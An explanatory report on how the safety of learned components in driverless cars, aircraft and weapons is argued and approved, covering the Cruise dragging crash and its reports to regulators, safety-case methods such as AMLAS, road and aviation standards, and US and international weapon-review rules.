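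A much cruder check ended the dragging. The woman's body was holding back the car, so one wheel turned at a different speed from the others, and the software eventually treated the mismatch as a fault. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software never identified them.

The car had also asked a remote assistant for guidance, but it moved without waiting for an answer. Koopman argues that it should have waited, and suspects that months of public complaints about robotaxis blocking streets had encouraged the pull-over design. A car stopped in a traffic lane can delay an ambulance or cause another crash, but a rule to stay put after hitting a person would rarely have blocked a street, because this was the first time in more than five million miles that a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian. False collision alarms would make such stops more common, though probably not common enough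 to outweigh the danger of moving with someone under the car.

### What Cruise told regulators

According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Cruise's remote contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself. An engineer posted about it in an internal chat at 3:45 the next morning, and more than 100 employees knew before Cruise met federal and state regulators later that day.

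At those meetings, Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed it, and waited for questions. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Journalists saw a version that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash also left out the dragging. The company had made a paralegal mainly responsible for preparing them.

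California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish that staff had meant to mislead them. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The agreement defers prosecution for three years (Claims Journal, 2024). The charge concerned a written report, while the law firm concentrated on the meetings, but Cruise's admission makes it harder to attribute the whole episode to confusion.

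The omissions also mattered for safety. Cruise kept its cars on San Francisco's streets for three weeks after the crash, presumably with the same rule for side impacts, and regulators could not demand a change to a manoeuvre they did not know about. Cruise says it updated the software and filed a recall in November 2023.

### Limits built into weapons

A weapon's designers can also use simple parts to limit how long it searches, where it goes and what it attacks. The time limit is the easiest to enforce, because a clock needs neither perception nor a radio signal. Land mines offer a precedent for time limits. Under a 1996 international protocol, at least 90 per cent of the anti-personnel mines that a force scatters from aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs flat, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120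 days. A drone's battery also limits how long it can fly, and therefore how far. At 30 metres per second, a drone with ten minutes of power can travel at most 18 kilometres, unless it has a strong tailwind.

To enforce an area limit, the monitor needs a reliable position. The conventional navigation that works for Bloomfield and Rushby's unmanned aircraft may fail in a war, because an enemy can jam satellite signals or send false ones. The drone can then estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows as it flies. If users allow it to attack within 2 kilometres of a point and its estimated position may be wrong by up to 500 metres, the monitor has to stop it at 1.5 kilometres, which leaves 56 per cent of the area. Matching camera images to a stored map can reduce the error, but if a learned component does the matching, the area limit depends on perception again.

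Limits on the type of target vary most in how well a monitor can enforce them. An air-defence system could refuse to fire at anything slower than 600 metres per second. This would protect airliners, which cruise at about 250, but would do less for fast military jets, whose speeds overlap with those of some missiles. On a drone with a camera, a monitor enforcing "attack only tanks" would depend on the same detector it is supposed to check. Designers can turn some bans on target types into area limits by storing the coordinates of hospitals and schools. A simple monitor can enforce those limits, but only for buildings on the list, and the Minab school was missing from the American list.

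Weapons also have no equivalent of a car stopping at the side of the road. A drone that reaches its limit may not have enough power to return, and if it lands, somebody may find a live explosive. The simplest fallback is a monitor that controls only the fuse and keeps the warhead unarmed unless the time and the drone's position are both within limits. The drone could still injure someone when it came down.

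## Safety cases for systems that learn

A company that wants to run driverless cars may have millions of test miles, thousands of simulated near misses and several runtime monitors, but none of these alone shows that the cars are safe enough. In a safety case, the company explains why the evidence as a whole supports that conclusion, so that others can look for gaps in the reasoning.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

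A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "the car is acceptably safe on the streets of Phoenix". Nobody can check that directly, so the writers split it into narrower claims until each can be supported with evidence, such as a test report or a calculation. At each split, they give an argument for why the narrower claims are enough to establish the broader one. They also state the context in which each claim holds and the assumptions they have not proved. Many engineers draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses this notation for learned components.

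The table shows an invented fragment of a safety case for a driverless taxi.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a pedestrian in or entering the car's path is in plain view, the car detects them at least 30 metres away in at least 999 of 1,000 encounters |
| Context | Night, lit city streets, dry weather, no more than 50 km/h |
| Argument | The car needs about 21 metres to react and stop, so 30 metres is early enough, and tests show how often it detects people by then |
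| Evidence | Brake tests, and 3,000 recorded night encounters without a late detection |
| Assumptions | The recorded encounters resemble those the car will meet, and the car can tell when it has left the stated conditions |

The brake tests are the strongest part of the fragment, because the physics is well understood and anyone can repeat the tests. By the rule of three, the 3,000 encounters support a limit of one failure in 1,000, but only if they resemble those the car will have in service, and that assumption is the weakest part.

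*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (IIHS, 2025) reports tests of three cars with automatic emergency braking, driven at 40 km/h towards a dummy crossing a road with weak street lighting or none. The dummy wore black clothes, sometimes with a reflective jacket or reflective strips. Two of the cars hit it in most runs, and neither slowed down when it wore the strips, according to the trade magazine Safety + Health. Few people would guess that clothing designed to make a person more visible could make a car less likely to detect them. These were ordinary cars with driver assistance, not driverless taxis with lidar, so the result does not show that a taxi would fail. Daytime results are also a poor guide to performance at night. Such braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall, but IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes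 — but not in the dark* reports no difference at night on roads without street lights.

Suppose nobody in the 3,000 recorded encounters wore reflective clothing, but 1 per cent of the people the taxi meets at night do, and it detects half of them too late. Its failure rate is then at least 0.5 per cent, five times the limit in the claim. Just 30 test encounters with people in reflective clothing would almost certainly have revealed the problem, since the chance of the taxi detecting all 30 in time would be about one in a billion. But somebody has to think of running that test, and another 3,000 ordinary encounters would not help them do so.

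### The "4+1" principles

In *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, Hawkins, Habli and Kelly reduce the many standards for safety-critical software to four principles, plus a fifth about confidence that applies to the other four. They illustrate the principles with failures of conventional software. Each principle is harder to follow when the software is produced by machine learning.

Developers must first define safety requirements that cover the ways software could contribute to a hazard. Some infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, registered a single keystroke several times, so a nurse who entered 10 millilitres an hour could get 100. Engineers who know about that fault can write a precise requirement to prevent it. For a pedestrian detector, the hazard is clear, but nobody can write a complete description of a pedestrian. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering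 and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues), which records discussions among experts, adds that safety is a property of the whole system, not of the learned component. A detector that reacts half a second late may be safe enough in a slow shuttle but deadly in a fast car.

Developers must also preserve the intent of a requirement when they break it into more detailed ones. In 1993 an Airbus landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its software was meant to keep certain braking systems off until the aircraft was on the ground, and the detailed rule was to check for weight on both main landing gears or for wheel speed. The aircraft touched down on one side and its wheels skidded on the water, so the software kept those systems off. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died. The software worked as specified, but the rule did not detect being "on the ground"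 in all conditions. With a learned component, the detailed rule is partly a set of labelled images, and it is much harder to show that thousands of images mean the same as "detect pedestrians".

The third principle is that the software must satisfy its requirements. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because its software mistook a brief sensor signal for touchdown and shut down the engines too early, a flaw that testing had failed to reveal. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Down one side, they break the requirements for the whole vehicle into requirements for its parts. Up the other, they test each part and then the whole against the matching requirements. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) relays Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks this V-model because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous. But a trained detector usually gives the same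 output for the same image. The probabilistic part is mainly the evidence that the detector meets its requirements, because testers can sample only a tiny fraction of possible images.

Under the fourth principle, developers must find and deal with hazards that the design introduces. In 2005 a Boeing 777 began to receive false data in flight because one sensor had failed and the software had resumed using another that had failed four years earlier. The software had ignored that sensor until a restart erased the record of its failure. A reviewer could have found this flaw in the design documents, but nobody can find out which coats a detector will miss by reading its weights.

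The remaining principle, the "+1", is that developers need more confidence in software that contributes more to the risk. The Boeing 777 depends completely on its main flight computers, so its makers used three-way redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, a separate hard-wired system can also protect the reactor, so its designers needed less confidence in the software. Mathematical proof is impractical for a large detector. Troubitsyna and colleagues' experts thought formal models of neural networks were unlikely to become feasible, although experiments with route planners had succeeded. The Sizewell approach is therefore more attractive for cars, and it is similar to the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby prefer.

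### Four standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions such as a broken radar or a software bug. Developers rate each resulting hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily a driver or someone else could prevent harm. The ratings determine a level from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. Suppose a car fails to detect a pedestrian, and this hazard has the highest ratings for severity and frequency. If a driver could easily brake in time, the level is B. If there is no driver and nobody else can prevent the collision, it is D. But the Uber car in Tempe reported no faults, so even a perfect analysis of malfunctions could have overlooked what went wrong.

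ISO 21448 (2022) deals with functions that work as designed but are not good enough. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test the scenarios they know about, search for unknown ones, and estimate the risk that remains. Uber's assumption that pedestrians cross only near crosswalks is the kind of flaw they should find. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but not deliberate attacks, such as stickers on a stop sign. Troubitsyna and colleagues call it "notoriously ambiguous" about assessing machine learning.

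ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies these ideas to AI in more detail. It is a "publicly available specification", a type of document that can come before a full standard. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI, manage the data it learns from, test it, monitor it in use, and argue that all this is enough. Uber's developers would have had to argue that the training data adequately covered people pushing bicycles across dark roads.

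UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, concerns the safety case for a whole automated vehicle, including its maintenance and the people who support it. Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists many topics and common mistakes that a safety case has to address, and it requires independent assessment and indicators that show whether the claims still hold in service. It sets no maximum crash rate and requires no driving test. A company could therefore follow UL 4600 and still choose a level of risk that the public would reject, though it would have to state and defend that choice in its safety case.

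### AMLAS, stage by stage

A standard can require evidence about training data without explaining how to produce it. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, to fill in that detail. Each of its six stages produces part of the safety case. Paterson and colleagues work through an example of a car that has to detect stop signs.

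In stage 1, safety engineers decide what the component must do in this vehicle. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames that contain one within 80 metres, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. False detections must occur in fewer than 1 per cent of frames. At ten frames a second, that limit would permit up to 360 false detections an hour, so the car's safety depends on later software that acts on a detection only when it appears in several frames.

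Stage 2 turns these into requirements that machine-learning engineers can measure. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds signs, places them accurately and avoids false alarms, and sets a minimum of 0.90. The detector must reach that score in rain, fog and glare, and with damaged or partly hidden signs. But a detector can reach it and still fall short of the 95 per cent target from stage 1. One that finds the sign in 90 per cent of frames, places it perfectly and never raises a false alarm scores 0.90. AMLAS requires developers to check that the new requirement implies the old ones, and in this example the check should fail unless they raise the minimum or add a separate limit on missed signs.

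Stage 3 concerns the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so staff have to remove signs that British roads do not use. They also add synthetic images because too few of the originals show heavy rain. The grades listed for rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and the data must include every one that can occur. Even 100 images of a stop sign for each of the 1,728 combinations would require 172,800 images.

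In stage 4 the developers train many candidate models, record the reasons for their choices, and select one. If several models meet the requirements, the developers must decide how many extra false alarms to accept in return for fewer missed signs. That is partly a safety decision, though it can look like a routine technical one.

In stage 5, people other than the developers test the chosen model on images that the developers have not used. These should include difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The testers also increase the fog until the model fails, and compare that level with the fog expected on the road. Mathematical methods can sometimes prove that small changes to an image will not alter the output, but they do not yet work for many of the large networks that industry uses.

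In Stage 6, engineers install the model in the vehicle. The car's small computer may store the weights less precisely than the computer used for training, so they have to repeat the tests there. They also monitor the component in service and check whether the original list of hazards was complete. A team that applied AMLAS to software that helps diagnose prostate cancer found a new hazard only after deployment. The software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

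AMLAS was designed mainly for components that learn from labelled examples. It does not fully fit software that learns by trial and error, as Pony AI's does in simulation, though *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends it to such software. Paterson and colleagues also acknowledge that developers still lack good ways to set precise safety requirements and to justify their choice of data. A team can therefore complete all six stages of AMLAS after setting the wrong numerical safety requirement in the first.

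### A complete example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to a learned component that recognises pedestrians for an emergency brake. The software, SMIRK, and the component's safety case are both public, so outsiders can follow a requirement through to the code and the evidence. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even with these limits, AMLAS required 34 items of evidence.

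This openness makes it possible to find weaknesses. The requirements allow the component to miss a pedestrian within 50 metres in up to 7 per cent of images. They also say that in 99 per cent of sequences of five images, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once. The second requirement is stricter if errors are independent, because only about 96 per cent of sequences would then pass at a 7 per cent miss rate. But a component that never detected one pedestrian in 100 and always detected the rest could meet both requirements. Whether that is acceptable depends on which pedestrians it misses. All the children in the simulator's catalogue are boys, and SMIRK is not designed to recognise people sitting or lying in the road, as the woman in the Cruise crash was.

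Borg and colleagues state most of these limits themselves, and they make no claims about night driving or real roads, which their safety case would not support.

### Justifying a decision already taken

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and may stop once they have enough to persuade a reviewer. The pressure is greatest when a company has already announced a launch date.

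The best-known example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems had completed the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open, and the safety case left out the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The Nimrod had no learned components, but engineers could make the same assumption about a fleet of driverless cars with a good record.

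Independent assessment is the usual safeguard, and UL 4600 requires it. The Nimrod was lost even though its safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to do that job properly. An assessor needs access to the evidence, enough time, and the freedom to reject a safety case without losing the next contract. Access may be especially difficult with learned components because companies tend to treat their training data as a competitive advantage, according to Troubitsyna and colleagues.

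A safety case can also include arguments against its own claims, which safety engineers call defeaters. In the taxi example, one defeater would be "the tests include nobody in reflective clothing". It would stay in the safety case until someone ran the missing tests or narrowed the claim. With a list of unresolved defeaters, the people who approved the Patriot system's use would at least have seen its known classification errors. The method is less useful for problems nobody has thought of, and a team under pressure may record only the doubts it can answer.

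Indicators tracked in service are harder to manipulate because they can prove a claim wrong after launch. Suppose the taxi fleet has 5,000 night encounters with pedestrians every day. If the claim is true, the fleet should average no more than five late detections a day. Fifteen or more in one day would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 days, so a bad software update could show up well before anyone was hurt. But the cars cannot count pedestrians they never detect, so staff would have to check samples of the recordings or compare them with data from another sensor.

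Somebody also has to act on the result. A single violation calls into question the claim that the cars stop for school buses, yet Waymo kept its cars running at school times despite repeated violations in Austin. A safety case could state in advance how many violations would require the company to suspend service, which would make it harder to relax that limit afterwards.

### What companies and armed forces publish

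Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving division and develops driverless lorries, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. The case rests on five claims: the vehicles drive competently, they respond safely to faults, they keep improving, they cope with misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. In 2023 Francesca Favarò and colleagues at Waymo described how their company builds its safety case, which covers hazards from the vehicle's design, its behaviour on the road and its day-to-day operation.

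Outsiders can check such documents for missing topics, such as whether Aurora's outline covers a remote assistant who gives a wrong answer. But they can't tell whether an outline's claims are true, because it doesn't contain the test results, the data or the unresolved doubts. Waymo's published crash data let outsiders test the broad claim that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, although outsiders still can't inspect the reasoning behind the next software release.

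For weapons, outsiders usually have neither the test results nor the crash data. The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks hazards by severity and probability, and requires more rigorous work on software that acts without human control. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain that learned software is hard to assess this way because it has no explicit specification to test against. They describe the assurance cases then used for AI as "ad hoc". They suggest that developers might instead set limits and argue that anything the software does within them is safe, but warn that this argument rests on assumptions that are hard to check and may stop being true.

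An armed force could publish the structure of a weapon's safety case without revealing which decoys defeat its detector. Outsiders could then see whether the case includes a claim about civilian lorries in the search area and whether anyone outside the programme had assessed the evidence, but they would still have to trust the assessor on the error rate.

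## Who must approve vehicles, aircraft and weapons

A company can write a safety case, have outsiders assess it and still be the only party that decides whether the product is ready. Whether a public authority must approve the product first depends on the type of machine and the country.

| System | Needed before use | Who judges | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the United States | The maker's certificate that the car meets federal standards | The maker, though some states also require permits | The federal regulator can investigate, fine the maker and order a recall |
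| Car under UN rules | Documents, audits and tests | A national approval authority | The authority can withdraw its approval |
| Airliner | Evidence that traces each safety requirement to a test | An aviation authority, partly through the maker's own staff | Independent investigators look for the cause, and the authority can ground the type |
| US weapon | Tests and a legal review, plus two senior reviews for some autonomous weapons | The defence department | The armed forces mostly investigate themselves |

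### Self-certification and the Tesla Cybercab

On 3 September 2026 Tesla began selling rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. No federal official had approved it, because US law does not require approval. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, carmakers certify that their vehicles meet them, and the agency checks afterwards, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. Most other countries require approval before launch, according to International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*.

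NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 cars. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will consider how far Tesla's certification depended on deciding that some standards do not apply to the Cybercab. The brake standard is probably the hardest for Tesla to avoid, because it requires a foot control and the Cybercab has none. Later that month NHTSA ordered Tesla to answer 21 requests under oath by 30 September, with penalties of up to $139 million, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026). The agency also asked whether Tesla had used temporary controls to certify the cars and then removed them. The public version of Tesla's reply contains no information, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

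Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in August 2025 to exempt its car, which has no manual controls, from eight standards. It received the exemption and began commercial service in July 2026. WardsAuto reports that an applicant must give a detailed analysis showing that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, and may then sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Tesla wants to build Cybercabs by the millions. *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company argues the car already complies and needs no exemption. By not seeking one, Tesla avoids the sales limit but also skips the only step at which federal officials would have examined a safety argument in advance.

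Tesla's legal position looks weak. According to Primary Ignition, NHTSA had already said publicly that a company could not certify a car without a foot brake to this standard. But a brake pedal doesn't make a driverless car safer if nobody will press it, and in June 2026 NHTSA proposed changing the rule for such cars. The cars would still have to meet the same stopping distances in a different test, EVWire reports. The old rule applies until NHTSA finishes the change.

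The audit will reveal little about how well the Cybercab drives. None of the federal standards that carmakers must already meet tests whether a car's software detects pedestrians or stops for school buses, so a Cybercab with a pedal could meet them all and still drive dangerously. A standard issued in 2024 tests whether cars brake automatically for pedestrians, but compliance is not yet mandatory. NHTSA says it is developing requirements for driving behaviour. For now it can act against bad driving software only by treating it as a defect, usually after incidents on the road. States fill part of this gap, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation for driverless services, but they get it largely by declaring that they meet a list of conditions, including compliance with the federal standards.

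The best argument for self-certification is that delay can lead to deaths too. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Keeping those cars off the road for years would not have prevented any of the crashes that human drivers caused in the meantime. But the argument works only for cars that are safer than human drivers, and self-certification lets a company launch its cars before anyone outside the company knows whether they are safer. Koopman told International Business Times that a dispute over a "creative interpretation" of the rules could take years to resolve while the cars stay on public roads.

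### Approval before sale

Under a UN agreement of 1958, European countries, Japan and others approve each type of vehicle before its maker can sell it, and accept one another's approvals. The maker submits documents, a technical service tests the vehicle, and a national authority decides. The first UN regulation on automated driving, Regulation 157, took effect in 2021. It covers cars that keep to their lane on motorway-like roads without pedestrians or cyclists. It first limited automated driving to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

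On such roads, regulators can write an exact requirement. In the original version, a car had to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cut in ahead if the time to collision at that moment was more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is the assumed braking in metres per second squared, and 0.35 is the time in seconds allowed for the response. If the car is closing at 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. A tester can recreate these conditions on a track and see whether the car passes.

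Nobody has a comparable formula for city streets, so UN regulators have drafted a broader regulation. It would require the maker to present a safety case, submit to audits of how it manages safety, pass track and road tests, and report on the vehicles in service. The regulators planned to vote on it in June 2026, and if it passed, it would take effect in early 2027. A parallel text would let countries such as the United States adopt the same requirements while keeping self-certification.

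Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds a separate approval for self-driving. A vehicle must be able to drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it, and the government must write its safety principles so that approved vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Since nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover, inspectors will probably have to judge a vehicle's behaviour in particular situations as well as its crash rate.

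The Act makes a company, not the person in the driver's seat, responsible for how an approved car drives itself. The government can fine that company or suspend its authorisation, and special inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame. Withholding safety information from the authorities is a crime, which would cover conduct like Cruise's. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so the scheme has little track record.

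Approving a type of vehicle once works badly if its software changes every few weeks. UN rules require makers to assess whether each update affects an approved function and, if it does, to go back to the approval authority. Under these rules, Waymo might not have reported its August 2025 release as a change to how its cars behave around school buses, because the company found the effect only afterwards.

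### Why aircraft certification resists learned components

Aviation authorities ask for much stronger evidence. Under European and US guidance for large airliners, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by flying alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Authorities therefore rely mostly on evidence of how engineers designed and checked the software.

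The usual standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace every requirement to code and tests, and all code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if software permits braking when the wheels are spinning or when both landing gears carry weight, the tests must include two cases that differ only in wheel speed and give different results.

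This method finds untested branches in written code, but a neural network has few branches. Processing a single image uses nearly every multiplication in the network, so one test can run almost all the code while revealing very little about which aircraft or runways the network will miss. An engineer also cannot trace a particular weight to a requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed guidance for AI in November 2025. Developers would justify their data, document the training, test the model on separate data and check it again on the aircraft's own computer. These steps, much like those AMLAS requires, would replace tracing weights. The agency is starting with systems that assist people or work alongside them. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration also wants to start with low-risk uses. It distinguishes models that stop learning before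 they enter service from those that keep learning in flight, because tests of a fixed model remain valid for longer. Neither authority has a settled way to certify a large network whose mistake alone could cause a crash.

Small networks are more promising. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 networks designed for an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones. But each network had only 300 artificial neurons and took in only five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, while a camera image contains millions of numbers.

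Prior approval also depends on the evidence the authority receives. The US authority approved the Boeing 737 MAX, whose conventional flight software could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The authority had delegated much of the review to Boeing's own employees and had not fully understood the software's power. After the second crash, authorities around the world grounded the aircraft. The US grounding lasted 20 months. Boeing had to show that it had fixed the fault before the aircraft could carry passengers again. Waymo, by contrast, kept its cars on Austin's roads at school times while it worked on the school-bus problem.

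### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". A government's own lawyers and officers carry out the review. The treaty does not prescribe a procedure, create an outside reviewer or require anyone to publish the result, and only a minority of states are known to have a standing process. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its policy requires legal reviews.

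Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target. The last question is mostly about accuracy for a rifle, but for an autonomous weapon it also depends on the target profile, the detector's errors and the objects in the search area, so reviewers need the engineers' test results. A drone that mistakes 1 per cent of civilian lorries for military trucks might be lawful over a remote desert base and unlawful over a city. Reviewers can limit their approval to remote areas, but no treaty sets a maximum error rate. If engineers retrain the detector, the weapon may need another review.

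### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, adds a policy review for some autonomous weapons. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three officials must approve it before the military puts it into use. They check, among other things, that the weapon attacks only within the time and area its users intend, that tests were realistic and included possible enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour. The directive also requires a legal review.

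Whether a weapon needs the senior review depends on the definition of an autonomous weapon. A drone that locks on to a vehicle its operator has marked is "semi-autonomous" and does not need the review. The same is true of a weapon sent against a particular formation of tanks that an operator has selected. But a drone that searches for any tank of a certain model does need the review, because a model is too general to count as a selected target. An American equivalent of the drone in Zaporizhzhia would also need it if its software was choosing among propane tanks.

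The directive also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, provided they target objects and not people. The exemption is understandable because such weapons may have only seconds to respond, but Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, is one of them. Exempt weapons still have to pass tests and a legal review. The directive does not apply to systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover Maven, although people used Maven to choose the school in Minab as a target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would require a new official definition.

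The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected, but sets no numerical limit on errors. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. This lets the senior officials weigh each weapon against its purpose, but outsiders cannot tell how strict they are. In 2023, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

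President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and requires a review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Annual reviews make sense for a fast-changing technology, but DefenseScoop (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego warned that rewriting the directive so quickly could put American and allied troops at risk.

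Other changes suggest that the Pentagon expects to delegate more to software. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised targeting doctrine approved in April. In the doctrine, the Pentagon foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor it, and says the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

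Congress might limit the Pentagon's freedom to rewrite its own rules. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would write the existing review into law, require weapons to keep records of how they select targets, and create a central register of failures and near misses. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the House committee's version leaves more for the Pentagon to decide. The Senate draft would also give more work to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

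### Delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of anti-drone weapons and sensors. Commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. A service may not repeat another's safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Approvers are to grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force, ExecutiveGov reports.

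Delay is a real risk. Suppose a is the daily chance of an attack that the new system would stop, and d the number of days that a faster review saves. Let q be the chance that the slower review would catch a serious fault, and H the harm from that fault, measured in attacks. The faster review does less harm if

a × d > q × H

In an invented example, a base has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an attack each day, so a review that finishes 50 days sooner prevents 0.05 attacks on average. If the slower review has a 2 per cent chance of catching a fault that would do as much harm as one attack, for example by shooting down a civilian helicopter, it prevents the equivalent of 0.02 attacks. The faster review is better at this base. At a base where attacks are ten times rarer, the faster review prevents only 0.005 attacks, and the slower one is better. A deadline that suits a base near the front may therefore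 be too short for one beside an American town.

Ten days may be enough for reviewers to read a complete file, but not to run any tests they find missing, so much depends on who decides when the file is complete. Having to explain rejections could also push reviewers towards approval, since each refusal creates paperwork and draws senior officials' attention. In its announcement, reposted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the department maintains that the memo does not change the rules for operating these systems or authorise compromises on safety.

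Hegseth issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November, of the counter-drone guidance. It keeps the pressure for speed and tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The main changes are to legal review. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), the new copy removes references to a deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate reviews. Completed reviews still go to the Pentagon's general counsel, but they now pass through the legal adviser of the task force charged with getting the weapons into use. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change.

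### The Geneva talks

Countries that want international rules have mostly worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In November 2026, countries at its review conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. A group of government experts will write it and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews, a Turkish broadcaster. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

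Most states wanted more. In October, 163 supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed that the Geneva conference begin those negotiations. The ICRC, which wants a binding ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest, said the conference had missed an opportunity.

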